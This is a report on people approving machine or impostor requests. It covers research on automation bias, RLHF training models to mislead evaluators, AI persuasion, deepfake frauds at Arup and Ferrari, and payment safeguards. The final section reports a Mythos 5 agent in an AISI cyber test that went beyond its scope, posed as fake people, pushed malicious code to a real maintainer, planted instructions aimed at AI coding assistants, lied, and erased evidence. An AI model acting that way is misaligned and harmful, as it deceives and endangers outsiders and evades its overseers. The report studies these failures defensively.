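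The curve is fairly shallow, and its upper end depends on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about a third of the maximum on the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Respondents had acquired their background in AI before the survey, so a related trait, such as an interest in technology, could explain part of the pattern. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher point does not necessarily mean more bias.

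Many respondents also had good reason to take advice. In practice rounds with no time limit and clear pictures, respondents correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, which is barely better than guessing. Sensibly, those who got none right in practice later changed their answers more often after AI advice, over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five. Advice from a well-tested human analyst changed slightly more answers than advice from a well-tested AI, so the effect was not limited to AI advice.

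Horowitz and Kahn's respondents changed their answers in 23% of all rounds with advice. That is much lower than Holbrook and colleagues' 58% and 67%, but those rates cover only disagreements. If the adviser contradicted Horowitz and Kahn's respondents about half the time, they gave way in up to 46% of disagreements.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was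 not (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

The cadets failed to switch to correct advice about as often as the civilians did (in 44.4% of the relevant rounds, against 45.1%), so they were not ignoring advice in general. This suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just harder to persuade. The measure is crude, though, because it cannot distinguish people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

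Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in technology and decision-making may explain the difference, but they cannot show it. Their statistical model found no significant effect of AI background within the two groups, so it does not support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The curve from the larger survey did not reappear, though the model tested only for a straight-line effect, in a much smaller sample. The cadets were also far better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, but a gap between the groups remained after the model adjusted for this. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and millions of people began using chatbots in between.

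The West Point result shows that cadets can resist wrong advice better than civilians of the same age when they have the evidence in front of them. It is weaker evidence about an officer who has 20 seconds to decide and instructions not to look further. The cadets were students, and none of them had spent weeks approving targets or had superiors shouting for more, conditions that the officer known as B. described in his account of Lavender.

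### Deadlines and penalties

That kind of pressure is hard to recreate in a laboratory, but researchers can create a mild version with money and a clock. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are bad at this, scoring about 55% in earlier work. Each worker judged a review, saw an AI's verdict, and then answered again. The AI was wrong for half of the reviews.

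Every worker did the task under three sets of rules. In the first, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, others saw the verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and others saw the verdict with a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

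Haduong and Smith measured reliance by how often people corrected their own mistakes when the AI was right and how often they kept their correct answers when it was wrong. Reliance is appropriate when both rates are high. The second rate is closer to a catch rate.

The deadline tended to lower both and slightly reduced overall accuracy, even though the workers had enough time. They took about 30 seconds per review without a deadline and about 20 with a 30-second limit. One worker said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed rounds but looked for typos and missing punctuation in the others. A time limit can therefore reduce checking even when people have enough time to check.

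The penalty hardly changed overall accuracy. It made workers spend 40% more time on their first answer and 10% more considering the advice, but the extra effort could not help much because they did not know what a fake review looked like. Among those who saw highlighted words, the penalty increased the share of mistakes that they corrected with the AI's help, without making them abandon more correct answers. Among those who saw no explanation or a written one, it made them abandon correct answers more often.

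Most of these differences were a few percentage points, and each worker saw only four wrong verdicts under each set of rules, so the details of the pattern may not replicate. One of them conflicts with a previous experiment of similar design, which found that highlighting helped people accept correct advice. Haduong and Smith found that, without added pressure, it made people less likely to accept it. The effect of the deadline is better supported, since it agrees with an experiment on simplified medical decisions by Swaroop and colleagues (2024), though Haduong and Smith describe that evidence as limited too.

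### Answers trained to win approval

In all these experiments the machine's errors were random. The machine did nothing to hide them, and they did not become more convincing from one round to the next. An impostor's errors can become more convincing as the impostor learns which ones people accept. Ordinary AI training methods can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This teaches the model to give correct answers if people can recognise them. But if people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the model can also raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

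In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models better at misleading people. They used it to train one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then compared each model before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the correct answer from two options. They could consult the text and the model's argument for its choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

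People approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, though the work was barely more correct. The clearest measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the scoring model had learned from ratings of similar answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from a public website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

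In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to about 35% in one comparison and from 53% to about 30% in the other. The evaluators' incentives had not changed, but the model's training had lowered their d', a measure of how well they could tell wrong answers from right ones.

The evaluators' comments suggest that the reading model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its code passed the tests evaluators tended to write but failed others. These test results follow quite directly from the training. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest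 tests available.

Some of the rise in the reading task must come from haste. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and hardly anyone could read that much in three minutes. An evaluator who cannot read the source depends on the model's account of it, so a more convincing account of a wrong answer will win more approvals. With an hour each, the evaluators might have caught most of the errors. Approvers in real organisations are often just as short of time, and may have nobody to check their verdicts against the truth.

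The effect appeared in both tasks and with both ways of scoring the reading answers. All of this evidence comes from one team, which used models that were small even by 2024 standards. The effect may be larger or smaller in current systems, whose developers also use other training methods. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector on their models' misleading answers, and it did no better than chance. The same detector had almost perfectly distinguished normal from sabotaged output when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

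### Deceptive explanations and skilled argument

A model can also mislead because someone tells it to. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers produced deceptive explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is false because..." about true headlines. Some participants saw only a deceptive label and others also saw an explanation, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two. Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could strengthen belief in false headlines.

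This is a problem for the common remedy of making the machine explain its recommendation to the person approving it. An explanation helps the approver only if it is harder to produce for a wrong recommendation than for a right one. Haduong and Smith note that ChatGPT could write an explanation for either verdict on the same hotel review. The written explanations in their experiment still raised accuracy slightly. But an approver who finds an explanation convincing has learned mainly that the system writes well, unless the explanation points to something the approver can look up.

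Newer models are far more persuasive than GPT-3. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

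Ordinary online workers shifted people's opinions by 4.7 points. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers shifted them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a later experiment that measured behaviour, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

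The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, and coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against it. The coached debaters and the slowed AI were equally persuasive.

The AI's lead over humans has appeared repeatedly within this project, with several models and on all ten policy topics, and earlier studies had found that AI matched or beat untrained people. But nobody has shown here that an AI could talk an approver into a harmful action. Policy questions have no agreed right answer and people risk nothing by changing their opinions, whereas a finance clerk can check a ledger and could lose their job over a mistake. People who knew more about a topic were also slightly harder for the AI to win over, with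 its lead over humans at 5.4 points among the better informed and 7.0 among the less informed. Even so, approvers now have less reason to trust that they can out-argue a requester, whether the requester is a machine or a person using one.

### What might make people harder to mislead

It is often proposed that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone, aircraft and hotel-review experiments all did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. The experiments cannot show whether the practice helps, because they had no comparison group who saw the advice first, and such a group might have done even worse. The researchers recorded first judgements to measure the effect of the advice. An organisation can do the same to learn how often its staff defer to the machine and, once the truth is known, whether they were right to.

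A disagreement between a person and a machine can also go to someone else. If a second person of equal ability had settled each disagreement in the students' drone task without seeing either answer, that person would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with the 53.8% that the students achieved by reconsidering. If the robot had really been 90% accurate, this arrangement would have been only slightly less accurate than obeying the robot in disagreements, which would have been right 78% of the time. This comparison is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it assumes that pictures which mislead the first person do not also mislead the second. Showing the second person the first two answers could reduce the benefit, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people defer to human colleagues too.

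Researchers have tested ways of slowing people down. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance on an AI in planning healthy meals. These features make people think before they accept advice, for example by imposing a pause or showing the advice only on request. Haduong and Smith cite work by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that a delay before the advice made people less likely to fix on it. Swaroop and colleagues found that slowing down people who relied too much on AI could improve their decisions under time pressure. All three studies support slowing people down, but they used different methods and tasks, and planning a meal is very different from approving a strike. A pause is useful if the person has something to check during it, but the hotel reviews suggest a limit, since the workers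 who feared a penalty slowed down and were hardly more accurate.

Training people on known errors is promising but less well supported by these experiments. Haduong and Smith showed every worker one correct and one incorrect AI verdict in practice and told them which was which, so they all knew the AI could be wrong. Many still followed it too readily, but one example of an error is very little training, and again there was no untrained group for comparison. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That is an argument for planting occasional false recommendations, so that operators keep seeing errors even when the system rarely makes them.

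The persuasion experiments suggest also restricting what the machine may say to the approver. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removed about four points of its persuasive effect, though it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. An approval form could impose a similar limit by allowing only a few fixed fields and links to the evidence, but honest requesters would lose the chance to explain unusual cases.

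## Deepfaked executives: the Arup payment and the Ferrari call

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos made with AI to look or sound like a real person. In January 2024, criminals used them to pose as the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, and an employee in its Hong Kong office sent them about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Six months later, a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive tried something similar on one of the carmaker's executives, who asked a question that the caller could not answer. In both cases, unlike in the nuclear alarms, the mistaken shootdowns or the strike on Minab, the person who had to approve the request was judging evidence that an impostor had made.

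### Fifteen transfers in a week

The fraud began in mid-January with a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to *‘Everyone looked real’*, Kong's report on a Hong Kong police briefing. The employee, who worked in the finance department, at first suspected phishing, SC Media reports.

A video conference removed the doubt. The employee saw and heard what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says the police believed that the fraudster had made the video in advance from clips and voice recordings publicly available online, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. Early reports had given the impression of a live conversation. After giving the instruction, the fraudster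 ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The Macau Judiciary Police's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024) says the fraud was discovered only when staff later contacted the company. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the money was already gone when the police heard of the case on 29 January.

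Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said nobody had compromised its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), because the criminals deceived a person rather than breaking into a computer. Out of curiosity, he later used free software to try to make a live deepfake of himself, which took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

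The method worked again that May on an employee of a trading company, who received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer, joined a video conference of nearly 30 minutes and sent almost HK$4 million. Known cases are still rare. The Hong Kong police recorded three frauds involving deepfakes between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, and one of those was a loan fraud with no fake executive. Greig believes such attacks are more common than people realise, and companies that lose money this way have reasons not to disclose it.

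### Where each check failed

The employee was the confirmation step, and had several chances to notice the fraud.

| Check | Where the evidence came from | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the first message | The employee's own judgement | The employee resolved it by attending a meeting that the fraudster had arranged |
| Recognising the chief financial officer | The fraudster's video | Public recordings were enough to copy the face and voice |
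| Seeing colleagues on the same call | The fraudster's video | One source produced all of them |
| Authorising 15 separate transfers | The employee's belief after the call | The same belief justified every transfer |
| Contact with the real company | The company | It came after the transfers |

The employee was right to doubt the request and sensible to look for better evidence. But a video call that the requester sets up is not an out-of-band check, even when the first request came by email, because the requester still controls the channel.

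The fake colleagues made the deception more convincing. Baron Chan, the police officer who presented the case, said victims of earlier frauds had faced only one fake person. Several colleagues on a call seem like independent witnesses, who would all have to be mistaken or lying for the request to be false. Here they all came from the same source, so additional faces provided no further evidence that the request was real.

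The 15 transfers were not independent decisions either. The employee seems to have judged once who was on the call, then made the transfers over a week on that basis. If the employee had judged each transfer separately, with even a 20% chance of refusing each one, all 15 would have gone through only about 3.5% of the time.

Neither the government's account nor Arup's statement mentions a second approver or a payment limit. Arup may have had such controls and the employee may have satisfied them in good faith, or the employee may have had the authority to make the payments alone. In either case, the request for secrecy would have weakened informal checks, since it gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about the payments.

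### The question about the book

The Ferrari impostor also asked for secrecy. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that one Tuesday in July an executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to be from Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and asked for "utmost discretion". The messages came from an unfamiliar number, and the profile picture was not Vigna's usual one.

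Then the impostor rang. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, and the caller explained that he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. The deal might run into difficulties connected with China, he said, and required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive was already suspicious and began to notice slight mechanical intonations. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said, and asked for the title of the book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. (The book was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni.)

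Bloomberg, which published Lepido's story, saw the messages, but its account of the call comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. The odd intonations added to the executive's suspicion, but they did not settle whether the caller was genuine, and he might have blamed them on a bad phone line, as people often do.

The question worked because it tested what the caller knew rather than how he sounded. An impostor can clone a chief executive's voice from public speeches and interviews, but those recordings don't contain the title of a book the executive mentioned to a colleague. Even a perfect clone would not help the impostor name it. The codes that authenticate a nuclear launch order rely on the same principle.

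If impostors who don't know the title have one chance in a thousand of guessing it, 99.9% of them will fail the question. A real chief executive who has forgotten what they recommended will also fail, but a second question or a call to their usual number can confirm who they are.

The check fails if the impostor knows the answer. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, someone who had broken into his mailbox could have found the title, and if he had praised it in an interview, anyone could have. The executive also knew the answer, as did anyone either man had told, although MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says only Vigna would have known it. A question with few plausible answers is also weak. Asking whether two people last met in Milan or Maranello gives a stranger an even chance of guessing correctly.

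While one impostor kept the executive talking, an accomplice posing as that executive could ask the real Vigna for the book's title and relay the answer. More simply, an impostor could take offence and demand to know why a subordinate was wasting time. The Ferrari executive apologised before he asked, and he was senior enough to know the chief executive's reading habits. A junior clerk may find it harder to question a caller who can apparently dismiss them, unless the chief executive has told everyone in advance to do so.

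Companies can also agree on a code word so that employees don't have to think of a question under pressure. But a code word shared by 50 people leaks much more easily than a detail from last week's conversation, and it is no longer secret once someone says it to an impostor. An improvised question is harder for an impostor to prepare for and needs no administration, although it works only between people who know each other.

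Almost any question would have helped at Arup if the employee had insisted on an answer, because the video was recorded in advance. The Hong Kong police recommend testing callers by what they say, and also asking them to turn their head while watching for oddities in the picture. Asking for a head turn would have exposed the Arup video. Against software that generates a face live, however, it only tests appearance, and it will become less useful as the software improves.

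### How well people detect fakes unaided

People detect deepfakes no better than chance, according to the review *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), yet many organisations still hope that staff will spot them. The review pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, who were right 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for images and 52.0% for text. The review counts these results as chance because the margin of error around each figure includes 50%. For audio, the margin runs from 38% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of fake.

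In a later review, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found almost the same accuracy but drew a slightly more favourable conclusion. They combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy, which was reliably better than guessing but still far too low to rely on when approving a payment.

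Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, studied a situation closer to a fraudulent phone call. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people from two recorded responses each. In one experiment, 304 listeners, who were not told that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When a real voice was paired with its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two real people with similar voices.

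In a separate experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They identified 60.8% of the clones but mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI. That gives a d' of about 0.7, far below the 2.5 for the hypothetical reviewer who caught 80% of impostors and refused 5% of legitimate requests.

These listeners did not know the speakers, and someone who talks to the boss every week might do better. But the listeners only had to listen, while a clerk on a call is also thinking about the transaction. The clips averaged about five seconds. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for spontaneous speech and 56.7% for scripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

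Keeping the caller talking may help a listener detect a fake voice, but fluent conversation no longer shows that a person is on the line. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked people to exchange text messages for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, and then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judges were talking to strangers, though, so they could not ask about a shared past. A question like the one about which book Vigna had recommended can still expose an impostor that converses fluently but lacks the answer.

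### Whether people have become better or worse

Public awareness of deepfakes has grown, but so has their quality. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game in which players hear a clip, label it real or fake, and then see the right answer. The new version drew 1,768 players and used 138 speech systems instead of 13. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly fewer than the 72.9% in 2021, but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

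Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more sceptical of everything but are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake. Signal detection theory suggests that players became more suspicious and also did worse at telling fakes from real voices. If only their suspicion had increased, they would have caught about 80% of fakes at the new rate of rejecting real voices. Their catch rate stayed near 71% because d', which measures how well they told the two apart, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. The players may be as skilled as before, since the fakes were newer and the game deliberately showed the difficult ones more often. At least some of the real recordings were different too, which could account for part of the apparent distrust.

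In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students from technical universities, five-second silent clips of people speaking. Each session mixed clips from two existing deepfake collections with clips from seven recent video generators, so differences between viewers are less likely to explain the results. Viewers recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the existing collections but only 52.6% of the new ones, while their accuracy on real clips changed little.

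Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which is a little harsh. Viewers called 24% of the real clips fake, so someone guessing with the same degree of suspicion would have caught 24% of the fakes. Viewers did little better than that against the most convincing generator, recognising 25.2% of its fakes. It invented the rest of each clip from a single real frame, so a fraudster making fakes of that kind needs only one good picture of the executive.

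*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports better results for another set of videos. Viewers correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real clips. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence would not have helped them decide when to check. The last column of the table shows d' calculated from the published rates.

| Study and material | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | d' |
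|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong, voices in 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, voices in 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Shykula and colleagues, existing collections | 74.5% and 69.8% | 24.5% and 27.2% | 1.3 and 1.1 |
| Shykula and colleagues, new generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, video | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |

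None of this shows that people are getting better at detecting fakes, and two of the comparisons suggest that new fakes are harder to tell from the real thing. The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. A finance department could not operate at these false refusal rates, since staff would reject between a fifth and a third of genuine callers as machines. If listeners with a d' of 0.7 wrongly rejected only 5% of genuine calls, they would catch about 18% of the clones.

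Training helps somewhat, but not consistently. Diel and colleagues found 65.1% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection with methods such as feedback and software assistance. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% for faces. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed such attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results. The brief course in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* changed listeners' brain responses but did not make their answers more accurate. Players of Müller and Choong's game improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, and levelled off at around 20 rounds.

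Software can detect fakes much better than people can, but it becomes less reliable when the fakes change. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that programs identified fake photographs with up to 97% accuracy but were no better than chance on videos, where people outperformed them. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that had done well on an older collection, and several performed close to chance on newer clips. Retraining one detector on a new generator greatly improved its results on some other generators, but not all. A company that buys a detector therefore has to keep updating it.

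### Checks that do not depend on perception

A company can instead arrange its payments so that even a perfect fake is not enough to release money. The detection studies did not test such arrangements, and the support for them comes mostly from individual cases and reasoning. This evidence is too thin to estimate a catch rate, but the reasoning is fairly strong because it does not depend on how good the fake is.

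The simplest check is to call the requester back on a number from the company's directory. The Hong Kong police advise a phone call whenever a friend or relative asks for money by video or recording, and contact with the real company exposed the Arup fraud. The same contact before the first transfer would very probably have saved the HK$200 million. The employee has to make the call even if the supposed chief financial officer has just explained why the payment must stay secret.

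A call-back fails if the criminal has taken over the real phone line or altered the directory, and it is delayed if the executive is on a plane. Call-backs also take time. In an invented example, an office that handled 10,000 payment requests and spent five minutes confirming each would need about 830 hours. If it called back only for large payments and new bank accounts, and these made up 3% of requests, it would need 25 hours. The office has to choose that 3% by a rule, because if it checks only the requests that feel suspicious, it is again relying on staff to notice a fake.

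A second approver adds protection if that person was not part of the conversation. A colleague who had joined the Arup video call would have seen the same faces and probably reached the same conclusion. A colleague who stayed off the call might also have been fooled by accepting the employee's word that the chief financial officer had given the order, much as the commander in Bahrain accepted the Vincennes' description of its target. The second approver should contact the requester separately, or at least check for a contract, an invoice or a board decision that the impostor could not have supplied. This takes a second person's time, and it means that someone besides the requester and the sender must know about every payment. A company can still keep legitimate deals confidential if it names the second approver in advance.

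Delaying a payment helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends. Suppose Arup had held every payment to a new account for two days, the employee had sent the money evenly over a week, and the fraud had come to light at the end of that week. The hold would have saved only the last two days' transfers, or about HK$57 million. A week's hold would have saved nearly everything, but every genuine new supplier would have had to wait a week for payment. A shorter hold combined with an automatic notice to the real chief financial officer would do more, because the notice would reach someone who knew there was no secret transaction.

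Payment limits reduce the loss even if nobody notices the fraud. They have to apply to the total, because a fraudster can split the payments. The Arup transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so a limit of HK$15 million per transfer might have stopped few of them. A limit of HK$10 million a week for each new account would have kept that week's loss across five accounts to HK$50 million. Legitimate large payments will need exceptions, and an impostor will ask for one too. If the chief financial officer can lift the limit by phone, so can someone imitating that officer's voice, so exceptions also need a call-back.

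## The AI agent that posed as several people to get malicious code approved

In July 2026 an AI agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The agent was taking a security test for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, but the people it approached had nothing to do with the test. Like the Arup fraud, the attempt relied on impersonation, but it used written messages instead of deepfaked faces and voices. It failed because a student and the programmer recognised that the code was malicious, which did not require knowing who had sent it.

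### The test and its permissive setup

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks where testers measure how far an AI model can get in a break-in. In each run, an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) had to find a protected piece of data called a flag. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything to get online. AISI also switched off the classifiers, the filters with which Anthropic and OpenAI normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most that the models could do. Neither company offers its models to the public in this form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI provided the internet access deliberately,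 whereas in three other incidents that Anthropic had disclosed that summer, its models reached the internet through a misconfiguration.

Nobody at AISI approved the agents' individual actions, so no human was in the loop. Staff could stop a run, but they had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time, so they were barely on the loop either.

The agents' instructions also had gaps. OpenAI says the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, says AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026) adds that AISI had given some agents the prompt for the wrong range. *Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real GitHub maintainer*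 (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the wrong prompt marked the intended route as off limits, which made the task very difficult or even impossible within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

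| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. In the table, Mythos 5 appears to have gone outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 21% of runs compared with 3%. However, the security news site The Hacker News points out that AISI did not present this as a comparison and has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were also different in kind. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), it put attack tools on the public internet and tried unsuccessfully to attack the range's own target.

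### Thirty-four hours

In the most serious run, the Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise after its permitted attempts failed. According to The Hacker News, a keyword from the exercise's theme matched the name of a software project, which led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent planned as if a machine in the range automatically installed this developer's software. It intended to add malicious code to the software, wait for the machine to update itself, and then take control of the machine.

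The software was myNetwork, an open-source network-scanning program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Under the name miraholt31, the agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The change contained a working bug fix and a hidden program for installing malicious software. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the hidden program could have compromised the computers of people who worked on myNetwork or later installed it.

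Besides using the pull request, the agent researched both developers and wrote to them under invented identities. It also sent them five file transfers, two with malicious contents and three with arguments for accepting the change. It hid instructions for AI coding assistants on the page of another project by the same maintainer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the agent also left a fake automated notice of approval for the next AI agent to read.

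Then Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned that the pull request contained hidden malware. The agent replied as miraholt31 that the change was harmless. It rewrote the record of its earlier work to remove the evidence, and later claimed it had left the malicious part in by accident after private testing. During the argument it used three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone pointed it out. Reuters (2026) based its account of Demir's story on an interview, archived GitHub messages and emails written at the time.

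The same agent also posted from a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. As Brandt, it claimed to be a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it. In a passage of its summarised reasoning that Willison quotes, the agent planned to post the review a few minutes after its own denial, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

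The maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons". The whole effort had taken about 34 hours. AISI learned of it on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its investigation has found no resulting harm outside the test.

### Who caught what

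AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the malicious code, and mentions separately that a member of the public had tested some of it. The other accounts give Demir a larger part, saying that he found the code, tested it and warned the maintainer, who then confirmed that it was malicious and refused it. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have noticed without the warning.

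| Person or system | What they noticed or did | Did they recognise an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | Found malicious code and warned publicly | No, he took the accounts for humans |
| The maintainer | Confirmed that the code was malicious and refused it | No public evidence of it |
| GitHub | Held the automated checks on a newcomer's change | No, the hold applies to newcomers in general |
| AISI's security team | Noticed unusual network traffic | Yes, on reviewing the agent's activity |

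Demir was suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment, but accounts differ on the order of events. According to The Hacker News, he tested the script from the agent's hidden instructions and then warned the maintainer about the pull request. According to SC Media, he found those instructions while investigating the pull request, and ran code in isolation after the replies had made him doubt himself. He may have run tests at both points.

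The test briefly gave the agent control of the isolated environment, where it looked for login credentials but never retrieved any. If Demir had run the script on his ordinary computer, the agent might have taken over his GitHub account and used it to pose as a trusted student.

He learned that he had been dealing with a machine only when AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. He also said that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He then asked Claude to help him assess the code, which another Anthropic model had written, and its assessment supported his conclusion. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and nothing published suggests that he or she saw through either account.

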